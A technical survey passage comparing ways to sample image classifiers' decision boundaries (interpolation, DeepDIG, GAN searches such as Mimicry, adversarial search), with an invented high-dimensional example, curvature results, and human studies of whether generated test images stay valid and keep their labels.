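Bisection reduces the number of classifier evaluations needed to search inside a GAN. On MNIST, Merabishvili and colleagues needed 504 starting vectors to collect 25 boundary inputs, or about 20 for each. Even if every starting vector used 100 classifier evaluations, a boundary input would take about 2,000, compared with Mimicry's 15,000. Two human assessors accepted only 11 of the 25 as valid images of the source class, so each usable input took about 46 starting vectors.

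They brought this down with truncation, which moves a latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Truncation at ψ = 1 leaves the vector unchanged, while ψ = 0.5 halves its distance from the average, which usually gives a more typical image. Lowering ψ step by step for each starting vector reduced the number of starting vectors needed per usable input to 11 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the number only from 21 without truncation to 20, but a fixed ψ of 0.5 reduced it to 7.

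A tester who cares about one particular image can use a method that needs less computation than any of these. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary searched for the boundary along the direction in which the network's output changes fastest, which takes one gradient and a one-dimensional search. The point they found was on average 1.06 times as far from the image as the closest boundary point from their full search. For 7% of the images, however, the line left the range of valid pixel values before it reached the boundary. The full search takes about as much computation as a standard attack.

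The computation required also depends on how many classifiers are tested. DeepDIG trains its autoencoders using one classifier's errors, so each new version of the classifier needs a new set. Mimicry trains its generator only on the data, so one generator works for every classifier for the same task. Interpolation needs no retraining, which suits Yang and colleagues, who need new boundary points at each stage of a classifier's training. DeepDIG would need 18,000 autoencoders for 100 stages of a ten-class classifier.

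## Which part of the boundary each method samples

Two successful searches can end at very different places on the same decision boundary. A hypothetical example illustrates how far apart those places can be.

### An invented example in 1,000 dimensions

Each input is a list of 1,000 numbers. The first is 1 for every member of class A and −1 for every member of class B. The other 999 are independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 in both classes. A perfect classifier uses only the first number, so its decision boundary is the flat surface where that number is 0.

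The closest boundary point to an example a in class A has the same noise as a and a first number of 0, so it is 1 away from a. Interpolation instead pairs a with a random example b from class B. The two differ by 2 in the first number and by a random amount in each of the others, so the distance between them is about √(4 + 999 × 0.5) = 22.4. The line between them crosses the boundary halfway, about 11.2 from a.

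The midpoint is also untypical of the data because its noise is too short. The noise in a real example has a length of about 0.5 × √999 = 15.8, with a standard deviation of only about 0.35. Averaging two independent sets of noise cancels part of it and leaves a length of about 11.2, which no real example comes near. Interpolating towards the nearest class B example helps only a little. With 5,000 examples in class B, the nearest one is typically about 20.8 from a, so the crossing is still about 10.4 from a.

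On a flat boundary this hardly matters, because the direction perpendicular to the boundary is the same at every point. But suppose each input has one more number, which is 0 in all real data, like a background pixel that is always black, and training gave it a weight of 10. The classifier's score is then the first number plus 10 times the last. It still gets every real example right, but the closest boundary point is now only 1/√(1 + 10²) ≈ 0.1 from a, and nearly all of the change from a to that point is in the last number. Interpolation cannot find this weakness, because every blend of two real examples has 0 as its last number.

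| Point on the boundary | Distance from a | Length of its noise | Last number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest boundary point | 0.1 | 15.8 | −0.1 |
| Closest one with a last number of 0 | 1 | 15.8 | 0 |
| Interpolated boundary point | 11.2 | 11.2 | 0 |

Photographs are a less extreme case, because neighbouring pixels vary together and the images contain less independent noise. But experiments on real networks show the same kinds of difference.

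### Lines between real images

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary looked most closely at what lies between real images. Their network classifies images as ships or planes from 200 numbers per image, which summarise its coarse and fine patterns, and gets 84.05% of test images right. They argued for searching the line between two images in steps small enough that the output changes almost linearly from one step to the next, which makes it hard to miss a boundary crossing.

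Most lines crossed the boundary only once, and these typically joined two images that were both far from it. Lines with several crossings were more common between test images than between training images. The paper also shows five unusual lines, chosen to illustrate how much the output can vary.

Although 89% of ship-to-ship lines never left the ship region, the share varied between ships. The least connected ship had such lines to 220 others, roughly a quarter of the rest if the network classified about 84% of CIFAR-10's 1,000 test ships correctly. Every pair of ships could still be joined by a chain of lines that stayed inside the region. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary conclude that the region is star-shaped, meaning that it contains some point from which a straight line to any other point in the region stays inside it, but the chains show only that the ships are connected.

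The classifier labels most of the space between two ship images as ship, which supports the idea that a line from a ship to a plane crosses a boundary between two broad regions. That boundary isn't flat. If it were, the probabilities of the two classes would have stayed at 0.5 along straight lines between pairs of boundary points, but they moved away from it.

On the image described earlier, a standard attack ended 0.494 away, while their own search found a boundary point 0.178 away. The directions to the two points differed by only 12.7 degrees, and the line to the adversarial example crossed the boundary long before its end. If the boundary is flat there, the crossing is 0.178/cos(12.7°) = 0.182 from the image. Bisecting between an image and its adversarial copy, as Hill and colleagues did, could therefore end very near the closest boundary point, although this is an inference from one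 image.

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, compared lines between real images with lines from real images to adversarial examples. They define a boundary's thickness as the length of the part of a line where the gap between two classes' probabilities stays within chosen limits. In their main tests, the limits are 0, a tie, and 0.75, as with probabilities of 0.875 and 0.125. A line that crosses the boundary at a slant covers the same change in the gap over a longer distance. In the invented example without the extra number, the line from a to b is about 85 degrees away from the shortest route across, so this distance is 11.2 times as long as on that route.

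Yang, Khanna and colleagues measured the thickness of the decision boundary in CIFAR-10 networks of several designs, along lines from training images to their adversarial copies and along lines between training images of different classes. In every network, the boundary was much thicker along the lines between training images. They attribute this to "boundary tilting", in which the boundary leans away from the position that best separates the classes.

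The measurement supports the claim that lines between real images cross the boundary at a slant, but not necessarily the explanation given for the slant. In the invented example, the perfect classifier has no tilt, and the lines are slanted because two real examples differ mostly in ways unrelated to their class. The training methods ranked in the same order with either kind of line. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of images with blended labels, gave the thickest boundaries, and training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) gave the thinnest.

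### The boundary beside an image

The closest boundary point would be a curiosity if it were a tiny isolated pocket. Paiton and colleagues tested this by measuring the distance to the boundary in many directions at once. They used two network designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, both trained on CIFAR-10. Each came in an ordinary version and an adversarially trained version, which had learned from images altered by an attack. They took 100 test images, ten per class, that the networks classified correctly, and did the following for each:

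1. Find a change to the image, as small as possible, that gives it a different predicted class.
2. Find the smallest such change at right angles to the first, then at right angles to both, and so on, up to 50 directions.
3. Draw 100 random mixtures of the first few directions and bisect along each one to find the boundary. Repeat with more directions included.

The search found all 50 directions for every image. Paiton and colleagues report the ResNet-50 networks' accuracy at several distances along the first ten directions, and these figures convert into counts of images. The table shows how many of the 100 images had a boundary point within each distance:

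| Distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For 89 of the 100 images, an attacker of the ordinary network can choose from ten perpendicular directions, each of which changes the predicted class within a distance of 0.25. Random mixtures of these directions usually reached the boundary at similar distances, and the distance grew smoothly and slowly as the mixtures included more directions. For one image, the average distance over random mixtures of all 50 directions was 0.093. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are neither isolated nor the result of sharp spikes in the boundary.

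The search stopped at fifty directions because of the computation required. That is fewer than 2% of the 3,072 directions in a CIFAR-10 image, so the slow growth may not continue as more are added. The measured distances also exclude boundary points with impossible pixel values. At least 40% of the random mixtures led to a usable point in the ordinary network, and at least 60% did in the adversarially trained one.

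The weak area was much narrower on MNIST. For an ordinary network, about 98% of the images had a boundary point within a distance of 2 along the first direction, but only about 15% did along the fifth. The digit images have many pixels that are already fully black or white, and Paiton and colleagues think this made the search harder.

According to the paper's abstract, adversarial training reduces distances to the boundary, but the paper's measurements and the table show that the boundary moves away from the images.

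Most of these nearby points are not in the direction of other real images. Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue that adversarial examples exist where the boundary lies close to the "submanifold" of the data, the thin, curved sheet of realistic inputs within the space of all inputs. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, add that when the sheet has few dimensions and the surrounding space has many, many directions lead off the sheet. Changing the extra number in the invented example moves an input in one such direction.

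Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples leave the sheet of realistic images. They generated letters by rotating, stretching and shifting characters from 1,000 fonts, which gave them an exact formula for the sheet. They then attacked a classifier of these letters and looked for the realistic image nearest to each adversarial example. It was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved off the sheet at nearly a right angle. They got a similar result on handwritten characters, where they could only approximate the sheet from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

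### Curvature at two kinds of boundary point

Paiton and colleagues also compared the boundary's shape between two test images with its shape between an image and its adversarial version. Boundary points between two test images presumably lie on the line joining the images, which would make these points interpolated.

Paiton and colleagues measure the boundary's shape by its curvature. The curvature of a line at a point is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there, so a circle of radius 10 has a curvature of 0.1 and a straight line has 0. At each point, the boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier has one such value for each of 3,071 perpendicular directions along it, and the mean curvature is the average of these values. They count curvature as positive where the boundary bends towards the image and negative where it bends away.

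Curvature depends on second derivatives, so they trained networks with smooth activation functions, which had little effect on accuracy. They checked their formula on spheres, whose curvature is known. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, where every curvature is 1, their error was practically zero, while a formula from earlier work was off by about 150.

The measurements covered 50 test images, with ten adversarial directions for each. The mean curvature was larger at points between an image and its adversarial version than at points between two test images. In ordinary networks, the curvature beside the images tended to be negative. The means are plotted without their values, so it's hard to say how large the difference is. Every point also had both positive and negative curvatures, which partly cancel in the mean.

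Part of the difference may come from the search itself. Suppose the image is at the origin of a plane and the boundary is the wavy line y = 1 − 0.1 cos(10x). The closest boundary point is (0, 0.9), at the bottom of a dip, where the boundary bends away from the image with a curvature of magnitude 10. Lines from the image to distant points on the other side cross at all parts of the wave. If the crossings are spread evenly across the wave, their average curvature is 0. A search for the closest point therefore finds places that bulge towards the image, even though the waves are the same everywhere.

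Results from He et al. are consistent with this. From each image and each adversarial example, they moved in random directions until the predicted class changed, using 1,000 directions for CIFAR-10 and 1,568 for MNIST. Around adversarial examples from an attack that stops just past the boundary, a small step in nearly every direction led back to the original class. If the boundary were flat, about half the directions would lead away from it. So the region assigned to the wrong class probably narrows to a tip near the image, as it would if the boundary bulged towards the image.

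Their directions were less evenly spread than they intended because they forced pixel values back into the permitted range. Paiton and colleagues show that this changes the angles between the directions, and none of the pairs they tested were still perpendicular. The result also depends on the attack, since the boundary was farther from examples that He and colleagues designed to survive small random changes.

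Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattened the boundary at both kinds of point, and more so beside the images. They also found a larger difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks along the adversarial directions than along random ones. When they repeated the curvature measurements on the larger WideResNet, with 10 images and eight directions, the pattern was largely the same.

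Interpolation lets the user pick both classes, whereas a search for the closest boundary point goes to whichever class is nearest, and some images have only a few classes nearby. Paiton and colleagues measured the variety of classes around each image with entropy, which is higher when the classes are more evenly mixed. In the ordinary ResNet-50, it was 1.01 for cars and 1.79 for trucks. Averaged over the ten classes, it rose from 1.52 to 1.70 with adversarial training, although it fell for birds and ships. A collection of closest boundary points can therefore include many points on some pairwise boundaries and very few on others, unless the search has a target class.

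### Where DeepDIG's outputs fall

DeepDIG probably samples the part of the boundary near adversarial examples more than the part where images look ambiguous between two classes. Its first autoencoder changes an image as little as it can while moving it into the target class, and the images that Karimi and colleagues print still look like their source class after the classifier assigns them to the target class. Paiton and colleagues likewise group the 2022 version of DeepDIG with studies of the regions around adversarial examples.

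But no published study appears to measure how far DeepDIG's outputs lie from their source images, and they could lie some distance away because its autoencoders lose detail. Karimi and colleagues' autoencoder for MNIST compresses each image to 100 numbers. In the invented example, a code of that size could carry only about 100 of the 999 noise values. To keep the squared error low, the autoencoder would replace the rest with their average, 0. This alone would move each example about 0.5 × √899 = 15, farther than interpolation does. The loss is far smaller for real digits, which are much easier to compress than noise.

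Karimi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each network's internal features and measured how far inputs were from its dividing plane, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the six networks, the average distance ranged from 0.55 to 0.94 for test images and from 0.06 to 0.29 for DeepDIG's outputs. In two-dimensional plots of the features, the outputs also occupied a different region from the real images, mostly between the two classes.

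This shows that the outputs are borderline, but not which part of the boundary they come from. The last layer of each network is linear, so two classes tie exactly when the features lie on a particular plane. Every borderline example is on or next to that plane, whether it is an altered digit, a blend of two digits or static. Interpolated boundary points should give similarly low figures, but Karimi and colleagues didn't test them.

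### Where GAN outputs fall

A search inside a generator should find the point in the second row of the table for the invented example, which is the closest boundary point among realistic inputs. It can't use the extra number, because the generator was trained only on data where that number is 0. It also doesn't need to average two sets of noise, so it can stay close to its starting image.

Stutz and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They trained a separate generator for each class, combining a GAN with a variational autoencoder, and used gradients to search its latent space for errors. The search changed images in meaningful ways, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8, and the resulting images were closer to the sheet of realistic inputs than ordinary adversarial examples were. These errors were also significantly harder to find, which is consistent with the boundary being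 farther away along the sheet than off it. They argue that these are essentially the same errors that a classifier makes on new data.

Their generators only approximate the real data, and they acknowledge that some of their adversarial examples were not strictly on the sheet. Like Zhao and colleagues, they also searched for any wrong answer near a given image rather than a tie between two chosen classes.

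It is harder to tell which part of the boundary Mimicry samples because it mixes the latent vectors of two generated images, as interpolation mixes pixels. If it used the same weight for every layer, the result could be far from the source image, but separate weights should let it change mainly the features that distinguish the classes. In the invented example, if one layer controlled the first number and the others controlled the noise, mixing only that layer would reach the boundary at a distance of 1. Weißl and colleagues found that their search tended to swap whole layers, so it may often change the image much more than that. Their measure of boundary distance compares probabilities, so it doesn't show how far an image has moved.

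### The frontier or the weak spots

Guan and Loew want the part of the boundary close to the data. Interpolation and adversarial search both arguably find it, though in different senses.

Interpolation has the advantage of sampling points between the classes. These points vary only in ways that real data vary, so they show how the classifier divides the space separating cats from dogs, and quirks such as the weight on an always-black pixel don't affect them. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's single crossings suggest that this part of the boundary is reasonably well defined. However, little or no data may lie there. New photographs of cats don't look like the average of a cat and a dog, so this part of the boundary could be very odd without causing any extra mistakes.

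If closeness means distance, adversarial search is the better method because it finds the smallest change to an input that alters the classifier's answer. Paiton and colleagues' results suggest that small changes in many directions can take an ordinary image across the boundary. This nearby part of the boundary is the one that matters for security. But if most of the points found this way are not realistic inputs, a classifier that never faces an attacker may rarely receive anything like them, and the boundary's extra curvature there is weak evidence of how it separates real cats from real dogs.

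Interpolation and pixel attacks may not be ideal for predicting a classifier's mistakes on new data. If Stutz and colleagues are right that errors along the data manifold (the set of realistic inputs) are ordinary mistakes, the relevant boundary points are realistic inputs near real ones. Interpolation misses them because its points fall in the gap between classes, and pixel attacks miss them because their points lie off the manifold. A good generator could reach them if it covers the data well and people still recognise its outputs.

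The two parts of the boundary become more alike in networks that resist attacks. *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* studied networks trained on data that lie on a known sheet. It found that aligning a network's gradients with the main directions in which the data vary made the network more robust and the sheet more nearly perpendicular to the boundary. Yang, Khanna and colleagues found a similar effect across 6,400 pairs of training images. In adversarially trained networks with thicker boundaries, the lines between the images crossed the boundary closer to perpendicular. In the invented example, robust training would cut the weight on the always-black pixel from 10 towards 0. The distance from *a* to the closest boundary point would then grow from 0.1 to 1, and that point would lie in the direction that separates the classes. The interpolated point would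 still be 11.2 from *a*.

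## Whether the examples resemble real data and keep a clear label

The images the three methods return also look different to a person. An input can give a classifier's top two classes equal scores whether it looks like an ordinary handwritten 4 or like a pair of trousers laid over a pullover.

### What the outputs look like

An interpolated boundary point shows both of the images it came from. Karimi and colleagues show blends of trousers and pullovers from FashionMNIST and call them a "sloppy" combination, because both garments are visible. Pairing images by their internal features also produced overlays. How clearly each garment shows depends on where the line between the two images crosses the boundary. Suppose a pixel is 200 in the trousers and 0 in the pullover. If the class changes when the trousers make up half of the blend, that pixel becomes 100, and both garments appear at half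 strength. If the class changes when the trousers make up 90%, the pixel becomes 180 and the pullover is only faintly visible.

Each DeepDIG image shows a single object. Karimi and colleagues print borderline examples for every pair of MNIST digits, and the digits keep their original shape. A 4 pushed towards 0 and a 4 pushed towards 9 both still look like 4s. They call the digits and clothes indistinguishable from real ones, and report that the cars and birds are still visible even in the washed-out CIFAR-10 images. No published study appears to have asked other people to judge DeepDIG's outputs or interpolated images.

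Mimicry, the GAN-based tool, produces new objects instead of altered photographs. Weißl and colleagues concede that on ImageNet these objects can be hard to recognise or entirely unfamiliar, because the search mixes features of two classes. Sinvad mostly blurs its starting image. To measure the difference, they subtract the starting image from the output and apply a filter that responds to sharp edges, so blurring scores low and a new shape scores high. Mimicry scored well above Sinvad on the more complex image collections. The measure doesn't work for DeepJanus, which draws in pure black and white and so scores high from its hard edges alone.

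An input can be recognisable without looking real. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, describe a digitally altered dog that looks extremely unrealistic but that people still recognise as an animal. An input can also be recognisable and realistic but lose its original label, as when a search turns a 5 into a clean 6. The overlay of trousers and pullover would probably count as valid if people only had to recognise some class in it, but it would fail Riccio and Tonella's stricter definition, which requires that a person can confidently assign a label.

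### Whether a boundary point has to look real

Karimi and colleagues give two reasons for requiring examples to resemble real data. First, they want to study corner cases that can actually occur, since these can have safety and security consequences. Second, training moves the boundary to separate the training images, and its position among inputs unlike them is a side effect. Measuring the boundary there therefore reveals little about what the network has learned. This objection applies to overlays as well as random static, because an ordinary training set contains neither.

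One reason to study overlays anyway is that the classifier still has to assign them a class. It uses the same weights for overlays as for photographs, so a description of the classifier as a function has to include the space between the classes. Overlays also lie between real examples, where Guan and Loew place the part of the boundary that matters, although midpoints are untypical of the data. A few overlays resemble real scenes, such as a double exposure or a reflection in a shop window.

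Which side is right depends partly on how the network was trained. If it was trained on blends, as in Mixup, the overlays are close to its training data, so Karimi and colleagues' second reason is much weaker. The reason still holds for a network trained without blends, where an odd prediction on an overlay is weak evidence of how the network will classify a new photograph of a pullover.

The same reason applies to some of DeepDIG's outputs. Few CIFAR-10 training images look as washed out as its cars, and Karimi and colleagues describe the borderline examples as distributed differently from the original data. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because if a network classifies nearly all real images with high confidence, any input that produces a tie is unusual for that network, however it looks to a person.

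### What people saw in Mimicry's images

Weißl and colleagues ran a human study on five image collections. For each collection, they randomly picked ten outputs per tool, covering all ten classes, and recruited 30 people through an online work platform. About 20 people per collection passed an attention check. Participants looked at original images to learn the classes, then ticked every class they recognised in each generated image, or "not applicable" if they recognised none.

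The table gives validity, label preservation and target preservation, which is the share of cases in which people recognised the target class:

| Image collection | Tool | Validity | Label preservation | Target preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mimicry | 0.965 | 0.460 | 0.422 |
| | Sinvad | 0.790 | 0.360 | 0.268 |
| | DeepJanus | 0.830 | 0.690 | 0.090 |
| FashionMNIST | Mimicry | 0.944 | 0.417 | 0.280 |
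| | Sinvad | 0.757 | 0.272 | 0.210 |
| | DeepJanus | 0.816 | 0.266 | 0.207 |
| SVHN | Mimicry | 0.865 | 0.240 | 0.325 |
| | Sinvad | 0.673 | 0.134 | 0.233 |
| | DeepJanus | 0.790 | 0.328 | 0.078 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 0.803 | 0.470 | 0.089 |
| | Sinvad | 0.589 | 0.255 | 0.120 |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 0.711 | 0.188 | 0.064 |
| | Sinvad | 0.707 | 0.243 | 0.064 |

Mimicry had the highest validity on every dataset, though its lead over Sinvad on ImageNet was negligible. Mimicry's label preservation was below one half on every dataset. DeepJanus kept the source label more often than Mimicry on MNIST and SVHN, probably because it only shifts the curves of an existing digit. Sinvad kept it more often than Mimicry on ImageNet, and Weißl and colleagues explain that a blurred 128 by 128 pixel image still has enough cues for people to identify the original class.

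Ten images per tool is a small sample, because a single image can move a score by 0.1. Sinvad's lead in label preservation on ImageNet is about half an image, and DeepJanus's lead on MNIST is just over two images. Mimicry's advantage in validity is better supported because it appears on four datasets.

The ImageNet scores also depend on how well people know the classes. People recognised some class in Mimicry's images in 71% of cases, but the source and target classes together account for only 25%, so in at least 46% of cases people saw only other classes. The ten classes include three kinds of shark and two kinds of ray, and many people would confuse a tiger shark with a great white even in a real photograph. Weißl and colleagues report no scores for unaltered images, so we can't separate such confusion from damage done by the search.

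*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026), by much the same group, tests Mimicry on ImageNet again and compares it with HyNeA, the group's tool for steering a diffusion model. Eleven people judged one batch of images and nine judged the other, rating each image's realism and answering yes, no or unsure to whether it showed the source class. Mimicry scored 0.287 for label preservation and 0.388 for realism (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.787 and 0.750 for HyNeA. The test was not quite fair to Mimicry as a boundary tool, because the researchers replaced its search for a tie with a push towards the target class. Agreement among the raters was also only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.336, where 1 is perfect agreement).

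HyNeA's result suggests that a generator can usually preserve an image's label if the search penalises large changes to the image. Its loss adds the distance from the starting image to the cross-entropy for the target class, much like the loss of DeepDIG's first autoencoder, but HyNeA minimises it separately for each image. HyNeA searches for misclassified images rather than images that the classifier scores equally for two classes, so its outputs are not necessarily near the decision boundary.

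### When the changed prediction is correct

A classifier that changes its answer from 5 to 6 has made a mistake only if people still see a 5. For Mimicry's MNIST images, people saw the source class in 46% of cases and the target class in 42%, so a classifier that switches to the target class agrees with people almost as often as one that keeps the source class. Many of these borderline images are therefore not adversarial examples.

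How often a switch is a real error varies with the collection and the tool. The next table leaves out every answer except those naming the source or the target, and gives the source's share of what remains:

| Tool | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | 52% | 60% | 42% | 84% | 75% |
| Sinvad | 57% | 56% | 37% | 68% | 79% |
| DeepJanus | 88% | 56% | 81% | not tested | not tested |

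If a classifier switches from the source class to the target class on one of Mimicry's CIFAR-10 images, it is probably making a mistake. On SVHN, the switch is more likely to be correct, because people saw the target class more often than the source class.

Riccio and Tonella found the same problem in older tools. They ran five generators until each had produced 100 misclassified images from 5s on MNIST, 100 from 5s on SVHN and, where the tool supported it, 20 from pizzas on ImageNet. Two people judged every image, with 220 people taking part in all. The table covers four of the tools. In each cell, the first figure is the share of images that both people considered valid, out of those on which they agreed. The second is the share of those valid images that kept their original label:

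| Tool | What it changes | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | pixels, by adding noise | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | a generator's latent vector | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | a GAN's inner layers | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | curves in a drawing | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

On SVHN, people accepted 90% of Sinvad's images as house numbers, but only 9% of those were still 5s, so nearly all the "errors" it found there were images of some other digit. Its 83% on ImageNet is based on only six images, because the two judges agreed on ten of its 20 pizza images and rejected four of those.

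Both studies leave open what the right answer is when people disagree about an image. If half of them see a 5 and half see a 6, it is reasonable for a classifier to tie, giving each class a probability of 0.5. But an average label preservation of 0.5 doesn't establish that people were split on each image. For ten images, the average is 0.5 if every image splits people evenly, which makes all ten ties reasonable. It is also 0.5 if everyone sees the source class in five images and the target class in the other five, which makes none of the ties reasonable. Telling these cases apart requires the answers for each image, and Weißl and colleagues report only averages. Riccio and Tonella discard the images on which their two judges disagreed, which removes many of the ambiguous ones.

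An overlay of trousers and a pullover has no single right label, so a probability of 0.5 for each class is about as sensible as any response. Overlaid digits are harder to label because their strokes can combine into a third digit. For example, a 3 blended with a 6 may look like an 8 to people as well as to the classifier. Some searches that fail by landing in a third class may therefore do so because the image resembles that class.

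DeepDIG's outputs are easier to judge if they look as Karimi and colleagues describe. If people still clearly see a 4, the correct label is 4, and a tie with 0 shows that the classifier has given too much weight to an irrelevant change. Such an image is close to being an adversarial example, and it becomes one if the classifier's top class is 0. With a 4 and a 9, the change that produces the tie may also change the correct label, because closing the gap at the top of a 4 makes it a 9. The classifier's probabilities alone don't show whether the correct label has changed.

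GAN images vary in whether they resemble real data and keep a clear label. Mimicry's MNIST outputs probably include altered 5s that people still read as 5s, genuine 6s, and digits that could be either. A tester has to check each image to count the errors.

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* describes a way to settle some of these cases beforehand. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) built a tool, Detect, that changes one feature of a StyleGAN image at a time and interprets the result according to whether that feature matters to the task. For a classifier that detects glasses, eyebrow shape is irrelevant, so a large change in the classifier's output after an eyebrow edit counts as a fault. A changed answer is expected if the edit removes the glasses. A vision-language model classifies features as relevant or irrelevant using the original image, the altered one and a map of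 the differences, and Detect takes a majority vote over several examples.

Even a relevant feature can change without changing the label. For example, glasses with thinner frames are still glasses. Detect therefore moves relevant features only as far as the boundary and has the vision-language model relabel the resulting images, so the labels depend on a second model instead of on the assumption that they stay the same. In the one case that Chen and colleagues measured, the glasses classifier's predictions matched the assigned labels on 93.5% of a held-out set of generated images before any retraining.

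Detect also changed its images less than Mimicry did. For glasses, Detect changed pixels by an average of 0.084 of the maximum possible, compared with 0.250 for Mimicry, and ended closer to a tie. For car detection, a simplified version of Detect without the relevance check again changed the images less, but Mimicry got closer to a tie.

### Why images go wrong, and what helps

Riccio and Tonella attribute invalid images to different causes depending on the kind of tool. Tools that edit pixels produce invalid images when they corrupt too many pixels. For example, DeepXplore's simulated lighting changes turned some images almost completely white or black. DeepJanus fails when its drawing model is a poor fit for the images, as with house numbers. Generators fail when a search pushes their internal values into combinations that never arose in training. Sinvad sets no limit on those values. Feature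 Perturbations keeps them within the range seen in training, and all 20 of its pizza images were still recognisable as pizzas.

Truncation is a limit of a similar kind, since it pulls a latent vector towards the average one. Merabishvili and colleagues collected 25 images at each setting, all with a changed prediction, by mixing latent vectors as Mimicry does. Two assessors then looked at each image and its source class and decided whether the image was a valid example of that class. Diversity in the table is the average perceptual distance between the accepted images, so a higher number means more variety:

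| Truncation (ψ) | MNIST accepted | MNIST diversity | FashionMNIST accepted | FashionMNIST diversity | CIFAR-10 accepted | CIFAR-10 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (1.0) | 44% | 0.194 | 92% | 0.240 | 52% | 0.424 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.215 | 100% | 0.173 | 64% | 0.400 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.152 | 96% | 0.166 | 68% | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 0.143 | 100% | 0.170 | 64% | 0.338 |
| Adaptive (set per image) | 60% | 0.252 | 88% | 0.214 | 52% | 0.421 |

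Moderate truncation made more of the images acceptable on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but somewhat reduced their variety. On FashionMNIST it could help little, because people accepted 92% of images without it, and it reduced variety more. With 25 images per setting, the difference between 80% and 68% on MNIST is only three images, so the best value of ψ is uncertain.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, truncation also raised the fault rate, the number of accepted images divided by the number of starting vectors. A higher rate means fewer starting vectors per usable input. The faults counted here are better evidence of errors than Mimicry's, because the assessors had confirmed that each image still belonged to its source class.

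The acceptance rates are much higher than Mimicry's label preservation, which was 0.417 on FashionMNIST. The difference in the questions asked probably explains part of the gap, since it is easier to accept an image as a shirt than to pick "shirt" from a list. Merabishvili and colleagues also removed any image that differed too much from its starting image before the assessors saw it.

They also tried truncation without mixing, lowering ψ until the classifier's answer changed. On FashionMNIST, the assessors accepted all 25 resulting images. This method can be useful. In one MNIST example, the assessors didn't accept the image at ψ = 1, although the classifier gave it the intended class. At ψ = 0.55, they accepted the image and the classifier got it wrong.

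Existing automatic checks are too unreliable to replace human judges. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators that reject an image if an autoencoder trained on the real data reconstructs it badly. The validators matched people's judgements 78% of the time. On ImageNet, they accepted every image, including the four from Sinvad that both judges had rejected. They also rejected at least 99% of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, although people judged 61% of those valid. Neither validator checks whether an image has kept its label.

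Scores that compare generated images with real ones have a similar weakness. Weissl and colleagues found that one such score, the Fréchet inception distance, had a correlation of 0.82 with people's realism ratings across settings of HyNeA. It is therefore useful for choosing a setting, but less useful for judging a single image. *TestifAI* (2026), which presents another testing tool, uses a related score and shows that recognisable and unrecognisable images can get the same value. Near the limit of what people can identify, some images with worse scores were easier to recognise than images with better ones.

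## How conclusions about a classifier depend on the examples chosen

Researchers also use many boundary points together to judge how complicated a network's boundary is and whether that predicts its accuracy on new data. Guan and Loew found that networks with simpler boundaries were more accurate. Karimi and colleagues measured three pairs of networks, and in each pair the more accurate network had the more complicated boundary. The two groups used different boundary points, measures and networks, so the choice of points may not explain why their results differ.

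### Guan and Loew's complexity score

Guan and Loew score a set of boundary points by how evenly it spreads out in different directions. They use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions in which the points vary and gives each one an eigenvalue, the amount of variation along it. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of them all gives the shares p₁ to pₙ, where n is the number of dimensions. The score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

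score = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

The score is 0 if all the points lie on one line and 1 if they vary equally in every direction. In three dimensions, shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 0.10, and shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give 0.63.

A circular boundary in the plane gets a score of about 1 whether it is smooth or jagged. Guan and Loew therefore score small patches of boundary separately. Each patch contains the interpolated boundary points between one training example and a group of neighbouring examples from the other class. They compared networks on two tasks, and made some of the networks overfit on purpose, by adding neurons or removing dropout (which switches off random neurons during training):

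| Task | Network | Test accuracy | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | three layers of 20 neurons, with dropout | 0.970 | 0.087 | 0.057 |
| Breast cancer | one layer of 1,000 neurons | 0.921 | 0.113 | 0.079 |
| Cats and dogs | three convolutional layers, with dropout | 0.730 | 0.850 | 0.873 |
| Cats and dogs | one convolutional layer | 0.626 | 0.877 | 0.889 |
| Cats and dogs | no convolutional layers | 0.583 | 0.887 | 0.897 |

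Guan and Loew scored 2,500 patches of 31 points for each network on the breast cancer data, which have 30 features. For cats and dogs, they scored 6,000 patches of 16 points. Every patch size they tried, from 4 to 31 points, gave the same ranking of the three cat and dog networks.

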